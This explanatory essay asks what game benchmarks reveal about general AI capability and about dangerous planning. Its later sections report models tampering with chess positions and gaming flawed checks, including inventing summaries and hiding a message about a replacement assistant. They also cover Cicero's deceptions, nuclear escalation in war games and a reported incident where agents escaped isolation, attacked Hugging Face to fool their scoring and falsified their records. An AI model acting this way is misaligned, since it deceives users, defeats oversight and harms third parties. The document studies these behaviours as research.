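Game scores track other abilities only loosely. Newer general-purpose models tend to be better than older ones at games and at most other things, so game scores and general test scores rise together. But among models released within a few months of each other, those with the best results on general tests are often not the best at games.

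Unlike AlphaGo, a general-purpose model can be tested on games, mathematics and programming. If game scores closely tracked scores on the other tests, games would be an easy way to estimate abilities that are harder to measure.

To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Harnesses vary so much that the same model can get very different scores on the same game.

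### Chess and Pokémon

General-purpose models were still poor at chess long after specialist systems had surpassed people. The research group Epoch AI (2025) gave models chess positions with a single best move, as judged by the chess program Stockfish. In December 2025, every leading model found the best move in fewer than 40% of them. Five months earlier, models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is a wide gap in performance between two tasks that both seem to need careful reasoning, though a person who reached that standard in mathematics would not necessarily be good at chess either.

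Game Arena, run by Google's data science platform Kaggle, has models play each other. It opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament in which eight models received the position as text and could not use a chess program. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Kaggle added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation, in early 2026. The tournament results rank models against each other and don't show how well the winner would play against people.

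Pokémon shows how much the harness can contribute. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned three of the eight badges needed to finish Pokémon Red. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game, but it used a harness built by an independent engineer that kept a map of explored areas and could call on helper programs for mazes and puzzles. The two runs don't show how much of the difference was due to the model. Finishing the game also doesn't require general capability. The blogger Rob Pitkin describes a specialist system with fewer than ten million weights that finished it after reinforcement learning.

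### Slay the Spire, with and without practice

The best comparison between general-purpose models and specialists comes from *Slay the Spire*, a single-player video game. The player climbs a tower, fighting monsters with a deck of cards and adding cards along the way, and must start again after one defeat. Success depends on choosing early cards that will still work against much stronger monsters later.

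In Epoch AI's SpireClimb test, models play Slay the Spire by looking at the screen and clicking, for long stretches without help. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that models which could barely beat the game a few months earlier now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the easiest setting, and that at the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none.

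*Amber Eye*, by a hobbyist who publishes as 8e9f, describes a specialist system that won 90 of 100 games of *Slay the Spire* at the top difficulty. It learned much as AlphaZero did, playing 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer. Another specialist system, AlphaDefect, wins about 80% of runs at a setting called Ascension 10 in the 2026 sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, according to Kaneko's (2026) interview with one of its developers, *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*.

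| Player | Original game, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Specialist system | 90% (Amber Eye) | About 80% (AlphaDefect) |
| Top human players, estimated | 85% | 95% |

The 90% and the 20% come from different conditions. Amber Eye played only the Ironclad, one of four characters in the original game, and it might do worse with the others. But it also had to defeat the Heart, an optional final boss, so its task was at least as hard as an ordinary win at that difficulty.

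Amber Eye didn't have to read the screen, because a modified version of the game passed it the state of play and carried out its moves. This probably explains little of the gap, since Astra won 98% of its easier runs by clicking on the same kind of screen. A misplaced click does more damage at the hardest setting, but only a great many of them would lower a win rate from 90% to 17%.

Practice and search matter much more. At an hour per game, which a person might take, Amber Eye's training would have lasted almost 1,600 years without a break. During the test it also examined 262,000 positions before each move. The general-purpose models had neither advantage, although they had probably read a lot of advice from players. The gap is therefore good evidence that practice on one game, combined with search, still beats general ability at that game. But because Amber Eye can't plan anything except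 a run of *Slay the Spire*, the gap shows little about which system is better at planning in general.

Amber Eye is also not clearly superhuman. A sample of 100 games leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points, so its true win rate could easily be the 85% that Epoch AI estimates for top players.

Epoch AI used the sequel to check whether models were relying on training data about the original, which came out nearly a decade ago. That data contains much less about the sequel, yet Astra did better at it. Mantell and Stewart note that the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so comparing the two percentages doesn't measure how much prior knowledge helped. Astra's result on the sequel does show that it can play well without many years of other people's advice.

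One study had a range of models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, play the original *Slay the Spire* at its highest difficulty. They struggled badly in the later part of the game because they played too safely, according to Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*. Avoiding dangerous fights keeps a player healthy early on, but it also means fewer rewards and a weaker deck for the fights that decide the run. If excessive caution is the reason, the models are failing at the long-range planning that the game is supposed to test.

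### Learning a board game by playing it

Amber Eye learned through millions of practice games that changed its network's weights. People improve after a few games, and a model that could do the same would be useful in a new job. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models can. They repeatedly play the opening section of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, and can score up to 21 objectives. They have the rulebook and can keep notes, but only the last few playthroughs count. The models' weights stay the same, so they can learn only through their notes and summaries.

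The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All three scored far below an experienced human player, who got 20 out of 21.

Much of the trouble was with basic tactics. When a hazard causes "fatigue", the player loses cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so players who don't deal with hazards first have little time left for objectives.

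| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | About 15 |

The models also experimented little. Players can build 32 basic types of deck, and the best may score twice as much as the worst, yet each model spent at least half of its practice playthroughs on a single type. Even a strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

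Epoch AI took the results as evidence that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on. It also warned that a different harness might bring out better play, and the picture did change within three months.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts at EBR-bench, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. It had found a card that let it avoid most of the problems of fatigue and travel. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* says that the best human player had used the same card, and that earlier models had played it without seeing how powerful it was. Epoch AI banned the card in September.

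The test was meant to measure steady improvement through practice, not a single clever discovery. That is a reason to ban the card, even though changing the rules after a model has beaten the test looks unfair. Epoch AI also found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other strong models. But finding the card was still an achievement, and a test that excludes it won't measure some of what Astra can do.

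To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI ran models with and without practice:

learning score = best of two playthroughs after eight for practice − best of two playthroughs with no practice

In July these scores were around zero or below. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. Later in the autumn, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's earlier gain does not necessarily contradict this, because a gain in one version of the experiment is weaker evidence than a gain under the standard conditions.

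For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its researchers' contacts, and two dropped out. Participants earned $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores, and could play for up to 60 hours. The best player scored 21. The remaining 13 people are a small group, and some already knew the game, so they would have had less to learn.

Epoch AI also had to measure human learning differently, because people, unlike a fresh copy of a model, remember the eight games they have already played. For people, it subtracted their best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the last two. The players knew that the first two wouldn't count, so they may not have tried as hard to score in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch AI saw no sign in the records that anyone had wasted those early games. If the human figure is too high anyway, the models are closer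 to people than "almost as much" suggests.

Small technical choices can affect scores as much as learning does. When a model's record of the game gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points, or two and a half. Generality Labs, which audited the July version for Epoch AI, praised it as a game test but thought the setup made it harder for models to show that they could learn. The auditors found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions uncorrected. Epoch AI refused to make models tidy their notes because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure.

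The later results showed that a claim about what models could do no longer held, but they don't show why. Scores could have risen because laboratories trained newer models on long games or on note-taking, or because the models improved for more general reasons.

### One hour to write a StarCraft program

In StarSkirmish, each model has an hour to write a program that plays *StarCraft: Brood War*, the predecessor of AlphaStar's game. The model can run practice games, read reports on them and revise its code. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) tested nine models in October, with five attempts each. Their programs played against ten competitive programs written by people and three simple demonstration programs.

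GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were nearly tied behind them, winning 37–39% of their games. But against three of the best human-written programs, Astra won 7% of its games, or about 19 of 270.

An hour is a severe limit. People have often spent years on the strongest StarCraft programs, so the 7% doesn't show that Astra is a worse programmer than they are. Giving models a day or a week and seeing whether the results kept improving would be more informative.

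The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents during its hour. Astra, Sol and Argon started playing them early, while their own programs were still losing. Weaker models rarely did so. Better models may choose better practice, so this doesn't prove that making a weak model practise against strong opponents would help it. Fable 5.1 did well despite practising almost entirely against weaker programs.

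### Games the models had not seen

Practice and prior knowledge matter less if the games are new. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 popular phone and computer games as short programs, which people played and asked to have corrected. The researchers then compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. The models couldn't react in real time, so the testing software paused the game every second to let them choose their moves for the next second.

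The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This figure makes the models look worse than a simple average would. Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1% as 1% and took the geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. For example, suppose a model scores 30% of the human level on two-thirds of the games and 1% on the rest. Its simple average is about 20%, but its geometric mean is:

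30^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) ≈ 9.7

The real results had much the same pattern. Models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and scored 10–30% of the human level on most of the others. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unstated rules.

These were 2025 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and models have improved quickly at unfamiliar games since. In March 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation Chollet helped to found, released ARC-AGI-3, which puts players in small game-like worlds and leaves them to work out what to do. It counts the actions a player needs as well as the levels completed, in line with Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

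That is much better evidence of general capability than a win at chess, because nobody had built Astra for those worlds. It isn't directly comparable with AI GameStore, whose games keep moving while the player thinks. The score also depended heavily on the harness. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's default harness and 99.9% with one from OpenAI. OpenAI's harness kept the model's earlier reasoning available between requests, so the model didn't have to start its reasoning again.

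### How well the rankings agree

McPheeters compared the StarSkirmish scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. The measure was the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the nine StarSkirmish models, ρ was 0.26.

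This figure is very uncertain because it is based on only nine models. A single model that came third in one ranking and ninth in the other would lower ρ by 0.3. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. McPheeters's result makes a near-perfect match unlikely, but it is consistent with either a fairly strong relationship or none.

AI GameStore has far more games but is even less useful for answering this question. It tested only seven models, and measuring a correlation between tests requires many models, even if a hundred games can give a precise score for each. The differences among the top six were not statistically significant, although at least one of them was a smaller, cheaper version of another model in the test. Perhaps size and general ability made little difference in these games, or perhaps the games were too hard for all the models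 to reveal any difference.

The comparison also depends on which general test is used. Astra tied for fourth among the nine StarSkirmish models on the Artificial Analysis index, but that same month it shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure. The table compares the Epoch index with StarSkirmish for the five models in both sources.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Place in StarSkirmish |
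|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 1st |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | Tied for 3rd |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 | 2nd |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | Tied for 3rd |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | Tied for 3rd |

Opus 5.5 matched Astra on the general index but did no better at StarCraft than two models with lower index scores. But all five models are within three points of each other, and two tests can't be expected to rank such similar models in the same order.

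Astra and Sol were also the only models that won more than a handful of runs at *Slay the Spire*'s hardest setting. This might mean that models that are good at one long, complicated game tend to be good at another. But two models are too few to establish that, and both come from OpenAI, so something in its training could explain the pattern.

StarSkirmish scores did agree with those on two other programming tests, one of olympiad problems solved in C++ and one of unusual machine learning tasks, though the second comparison covered only seven of the nine models. McPheeters suggests that laboratories tune their models for the best-known tests, and that those scores therefore no longer reflect wider ability. That is plausible, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. StarSkirmish contestants write C++, so their scores should agree with those on other C++ problems, and this agreement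 is weak evidence about their ability to play games.

Changes in StarSkirmish may also partly explain its disagreement with the well-known tests. Scores on its first version closely matched those on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of work on a computer's command line, but scores on the second did not. For the second version, McPheeters changed the harness, the amount of reasoning, the scoring and some of the models.

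### Why a correlation can be too high

Comparing old models with new ones almost guarantees a high correlation. The figures below are made up.

| Model | Year | Game score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 10 | 35 |
| B | 2025 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 2026 | 70 | 85 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 75 |

Across all four models, the ordinary correlation between the two scores is 0.93. But within each year, the model with the higher game score has the lower mathematics score, so someone who used the game to choose between C and D for mathematical work would choose the wrong one. The positive correlation comes entirely from the progress between 2025 and 2026, when laboratories used more computing power and better training, and both scores went up.

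Within six months, leading models went from barely beating *Slay the Spire* to winning nearly every run at the easiest setting, and their results in mathematics and programming also improved greatly. A chart of all these models will therefore show a strong relationship between game scores and other scores, whether or not the same abilities are behind both. Comparing only models released at about the same time removes most of the effect of this shared improvement, but usually leaves fewer than ten models.

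Training data can raise the correlation between game scores and other test scores too. Training on more of the internet exposes a model to more game guides and more exam questions, so it may do better at both games and exams without reasoning any better. New games such as the *Slay the Spire* sequel reduce this problem until people write guides to them. Training can also lower the correlation if a laboratory prepares its models for famous tests and ignores games.

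The harness, the software that runs a model, has similar effects. If one company's harness preserves a model's reasoning and another's doesn't, the first company's models will do better at any long task, including long games. Game scores will then track scores on other long tasks partly because of the harness. Testing every model in the same harness doesn't fully solve this, since EBR-bench found that the same compaction setting helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Claude Fable 5.

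Random variation in scores has the opposite effect, making two tests look less related than they are. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst attempts at StarSkirmish were 18 points apart, while the averages of the models in third to fifth place differed by no more than two points. Another five attempts could easily change the order of those three models.

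## What have games shown about planning that could be dangerous?

A game result might matter for safety even if it predicts a model's other scores poorly, because games reward planning and much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that plan well towards bad ends. But most games test only planning, and a system needs more than that to be dangerous.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) described the kind of AI system he thought might one day take control away from people. It would have what he called advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

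Advanced capability means beating the best people at work that brings real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means choosing and carrying out actions to reach a goal, guided by a model of what those actions will cause. Strategic awareness means this model also covers power in the real world. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it would use those predictions in its plans.

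A system with all three properties could work out that money, computing power and staying switched on would help with almost any goal. If its goal were bad, it would then have a reason to resist correction. A system with these properties isn't necessarily dangerous, since its aims might be harmless. Carlsmith also deliberately set the bar for capability low, so some systems with all three properties would pose little threat.

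The table applies Carlsmith's definitions to four programs from earlier sections and to Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy. It also covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Carlsmith himself counted AlphaZero as a planner and left open whether AlphaStar is one.

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
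|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No, only chess | Yes, it searched for moves that led to good positions | No, it represented only the chessboard |
| AlphaZero | No, only board games | Yes, it searched using learned predictions of the result | No, it represented only the board |
| Pluribus | No, only poker | Yes, it looked a few moves ahead | No, it represented only cards and bets |
| AlphaStar | No, only StarCraft | Unclear, since it used no search during a game | No, it represented only the game |
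| Cicero | No, it negotiated only within Diplomacy | Yes, it predicted other players' moves and planned around them | No, it modelled people only as Diplomacy players |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Partly, since they broke into a real company's systems but may not beat the best human hackers | Yes, they ran projects with many stages | Partly, since they reasoned about how OpenAI recorded and graded them |

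A program that only writes plans doesn't count as a planner under this definition. A language model asked for an excellent business plan may produce one without having any goal that the plan serves. Carlsmith thought that GPT-3 might be doing something like planning as it wrote, but that its output alone couldn't show whether it was.

### Why deeper search doesn't lead out of the game

Deep Blue examined only chess positions, which did not include IBM, the power supply or the people who could end the match. A search ten times as deep would have found better chess moves, but it would not have found a way to stop somebody from unplugging the machine, even though being unplugged would have ended its chances of winning.

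Strategic awareness also wouldn't have helped Deep Blue win at chess or Ataraxos win at Stratego, so even a perfect record at chess doesn't test that condition.

By the same reasoning, game wins were no reason for reassurance. AlphaZero had no information about the outside world in 2017, but this did not show that systems with such information were far off. Language models soon learned a great deal about the world from text, including how companies train AI systems and shut them down. In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Five years later, companies were routinely giving these language models long tasks and access to computers.

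### Cicero and the problem of honesty

Diplomacy seemed a better test because its players have to deal with people. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, combined a language model with a separate planner. Before each round of moves, the planner predicted what every player was likely to do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chose moves for Cicero that responded well to those predictions. The language model wrote messages to fit the planned moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position.

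A planner that assumed everyone would play perfectly would have predicted people badly, so Meta kept its predictions close to human play. In simplified form, the rule was:

chance of a move ∝ chance that a person would play it × e^(value of the move ÷ λ)

The number λ controls how much human habits count compared with the value of the move. In a made-up example, people in some position attack 20% of the time and hold back 80%. If attacking is worth 0.5 more than holding back and λ is 0.25, the weight on attacking is multiplied by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. The weights become 1.48 and 0.80, so the chance of an attack rises from 20% to about 65%.

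Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league, against people who did not know they were playing a program. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This result is strong but not superhuman, because it doesn't show that Cicero could reliably beat the best human players.

Cicero's developers at Meta wanted it to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" (quoted in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, 2026), and they left deceptive messages out of its training data. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) reviewed records of Cicero's games and found many deceptions that Meta had not mentioned in its paper.

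In one game, Cicero, playing France, made England a promise while planning with Germany to break it. It won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues also describe it breaking an agreement by attacking Russia, and telling another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples probably have different causes. Cicero worked out a new plan every turn, so it could make a promise that matched its current plan, then break that promise when it found a better move. The victim would feel betrayed, although Cicero had not planned the betrayal when it made the promise. The promise to England is more serious because it conflicted with a plan that Cicero was already discussing. The remark about a girlfriend may have had nothing to do with planning, since the language model had learned from the messages of human players, who make excuses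 like that.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* attributes Cicero's deception to the game itself. Players do worse in Diplomacy if they reveal a coming attack, and one of Cicero's filters removed messages that would have revealed one. A program can therefore often mislead people by withholding key facts, even if its developers remove lies from its training data.

Park and colleagues collected examples of Cicero deceiving people but did not measure how often it did so, so their evidence can't show that it was less honest than a typical player. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later compared Cicero with human players in games where people marked the messages they thought were lies and the players they thought were programs. Cicero usually won, but people could reliably identify it, and it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players.

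Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" may therefore have been fair by the standards of Diplomacy, but Park and colleagues were right that building it to be honest had not prevented deception. If Cicero was less persuasive than its opponents, as the later test suggests, it must have won mainly by choosing better moves. In that case, its league ranking is weak evidence that it could manipulate anyone outside the game.

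### Tampering with a chess game

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, asked seven language models to beat the chess program Stockfish. None of them played nearly well enough to win, but unlike Deep Blue, they could affect the computer running the game as well as move the pieces.

TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its chess games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its games. In one game it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then altered the stored position in its favour. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers hinted at the possibility. Two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not try, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards.

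The rates did not stay at zero. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, gives rates of 74% for OpenAI's later model o3 and 8% for DeepSeek R1 in the same chess study. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) reports a similar test using a game of tic-tac-toe that the models could not win fairly.

| Test | Model | Games in which it tried to cheat |
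|---|---|---|
| Chess | o1-preview | 37% |
| Chess | o3 | 74% |
| Chess | DeepSeek R1 | 11%, or 8% in the later figures |
| Chess | o1 and o3-mini | 0% |
| Tic-tac-toe | o3-mini | 37.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe | o1 | 17.5% |

The two models that never cheated at chess cheated fairly often at tic-tac-toe, so no single percentage describes a model's tendency to cheat. The cheating rate across all models also rose to 77.3% when Malmqvist told them that the task needed a creative solution. When he told them not to lose, they often just left the game.

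Summerfield and colleagues object that Palisade's definition of cheating included unexpected moves. Palisade reasoned that a model might make such moves to confuse Stockfish, but a model that plays badly also makes them. This casts some doubt on the low figure for DeepSeek R1. It doesn't affect the 74% figure for o3, which is based on attempts to rewrite the position and which Summerfield and colleagues accept.

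The researchers had asked the models for a win and had not forbidden tampering, but almost anyone asked to beat a chess program would understand that changing the position doesn't count. The models either failed to understand this or understood it and cheated anyway. Either would be a problem in an assistant with access to somebody's accounts.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) later tested for similar behaviour in Wordle and two sliding or stacking puzzles, each with deliberate flaws that a model could exploit. Five models played each puzzle at five levels of difficulty, ten times per level. Most exploited the flaws more often as the puzzles got harder. Palisade's nearly impossible task therefore probably produced a higher rate of exploits than an easier opponent would have.

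Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call the chess and tic-tac-toe tests toy settings and replace them with eight others, most of which imitate ordinary work. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but the file for one article is empty. The automatic check covers only the format of the answers, so a model can pass by inventing a summary. In another, a model has not met its sales quota and can reach it only by recording sales that don't count. Every model they tested exploited flaws like these in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

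They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, a developer had trained the first model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems to produce the second. The second model exploited gaps more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase across the pairs was 301% in programming tasks and 43% in the others.

This is the best evidence that the training itself encourages such behaviour, because the models in each pair share an origin. However, part of the increase may just reflect greater skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to reach a point where they could cheat. Telling models not to exploit the gap, or giving them a way to abandon the task, lowered the rates a lot but not to zero.

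### Simulated wars

Unlike chess, war games test whether a model can reason about power. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

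On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action and announced what it intended to do. It then chose its real action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time. The software occasionally replaced a side's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only that side learned that this was an accident.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
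|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading unless it is read with the accidental escalations in mind. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action and the software escalated that choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see its record but never adapted.

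GPT-5.2's results changed most between scenarios. Against the other two models, it lost all four games that had no deadline and won six of the eight that had one. If its six wins had been spread at random over the twelve games, the chance of none falling in the four without a deadline would be about 3%. That suggests a real difference, but each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios could have caused it.

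The most striking result is that no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". The rules make it less so, because they rewarded escalation:

territory gained ∝ own level of escalation − opponent's level of escalation

A side won outright once it had gained enough territory. A player that conceded while its opponent pressed on lost ground faster, and mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Under those rules, refusing to concede is often just good play. The result would be more worrying if the models had behaved the same way in a version of the game where escalation usually left both sides worse off.

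A second objection is that the models were acting out a familiar story. Payne described one leader to them as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, and the models repeated this in their reasoning. Claude, playing that leader, referred to its "cunning and pragmatic nature". Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. A model could get most of these remarks from the character description, so they may not show strategic self-knowledge.

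Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. He adds that if the models had been copying the Cold War, they should have managed crises carefully and stopped short of nuclear use. His first point shows that the models differ, but actors also differ when they play the same part, so the models could still have been playing a role. His second point overlooks that language models are also trained on text about novels and films in which reckless leaders handle nuclear crises.

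Earlier studies have similar limits. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a crisis between the United States and China to both models and national security experts, and by Payne's account the models were significantly more aggressive. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario, which fits the objection about stories. Payne's own experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less under his rules.

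These simulations show that models can reason about threats, reputation and the uses of power, which no chess program could do. But the models were reasoning about an invented country's power. Strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense also requires a model to reason about its own position and act on its conclusions.

### The dispute over what such behaviour means

Games have nevertheless given one good reason for concern. If training rewards only success, and deception or rule-bending leads to success, training will tend to produce them. Libratus's bluffs came out of a calculation, so nobody had to give it a wish to deceive people. The first program that beat KataGo did so through a technicality in the scoring. Cicero misled people although its developers wanted it to be honest, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming made models more likely to exploit loopholes in quite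 different tasks. Companies also use training that rewards success on general-purpose models, so the argument applies to those models even if a poker program can only play poker.

The examples are not equally strong evidence of dangerous planning. Bluffing is legal in poker, so a program that learns to bluff has found a good move. This doesn't show that the program would break a rule, since it has no way to break one. The chess test was informative because the models could access the computer running the game. Chess itself mattered little, and tic-tac-toe and data entry worked just as well for the test.

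Summerfield and colleagues question how much of this counts as scheming, which they define as secretly and strategically pursuing aims that people did not intend. They compare the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him.

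They think AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and operated it for the model.

Their second complaint is that many experiments lack a proper control. Typically, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its work at all costs and to allow itself to be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also testing the model with conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model behaves just as inconsistently, the experiment has shown only that contradictory instructions produce inconsistent behaviour.

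They also argue that a language model can play many characters, so its behavior in one story doesn't show that it has a fixed desire. Similarly, a convincing performance as a gangster isn't evidence that the actor is likely to commit crimes.

These criticisms apply most strongly to the war simulations, which had characters, a dramatic plot and no human comparison. They apply less to the newer work on exploiting gaps, where Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built controls into some of their tests. In one, a model sorting a user's email finds a message recommending a better email assistant. They measured how much more often the model hid this message than a similar one about replacing a different product, so a general habit of ignoring such messages would not count. They also compared models before and after training as a control. Still, some models remarked that they seemed to be in a test,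 so their behavior might differ outside tests.

The argument about acting also has less force once a model can use real computers, because an agent playing a burglar can take real data. The reason for the misbehaviour still matters for predicting when it will occur. If a model misbehaves only because a story prompts it to, removing the story should stop the behaviour. If the model learned the habit from training on hard tasks, the behaviour should appear wherever the tasks are hard enough.

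### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring. METR also found that agents had worked on falsifying the records of their own actions.

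Nobody could have predicted from wins at chess, Go, poker or StarCraft that later AI systems would be willing to attack a company to pass a test, because the game results would have been the same either way.

The cheating experiments gave a partial warning. In Palisade's study, as in July 2026, models with access to a computer faced a task they could hardly complete honestly, and some attacked the test instead. The puzzle experiments had linked cheating to difficulty. Together, these results were good reason to expect that agents given impossible tasks would look for ways around the scoring. The warning came from what the models did outside the game, and similar tests without games would have given it too.

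Nothing in those experiments pointed to the scale of the attack or the cooperation behind it. Cotra (2026), who was one of the investigators and studies such risks for a living, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In the typical publicly known case from six months earlier, a single agent had altered a test or looked at an answer file.

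Cotra thinks the incident went more than halfway towards an AI takeover, compared with those earlier cases. That is a personal judgement, and one reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. The two views are compatible, since on Carlsmith's account a system can seek power simply because power helps with its task.

Some game programs had cooperated before. The five copies of OpenAI Five played Dota as a team, but the game requires teamwork and OpenAI had trained them for it. The July agents were supposed to work alone. Palisade's chess experiment could not have shown what they would do together, because each model in it played by itself.

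## What do today's agentic benchmarks show about ability outside the test?

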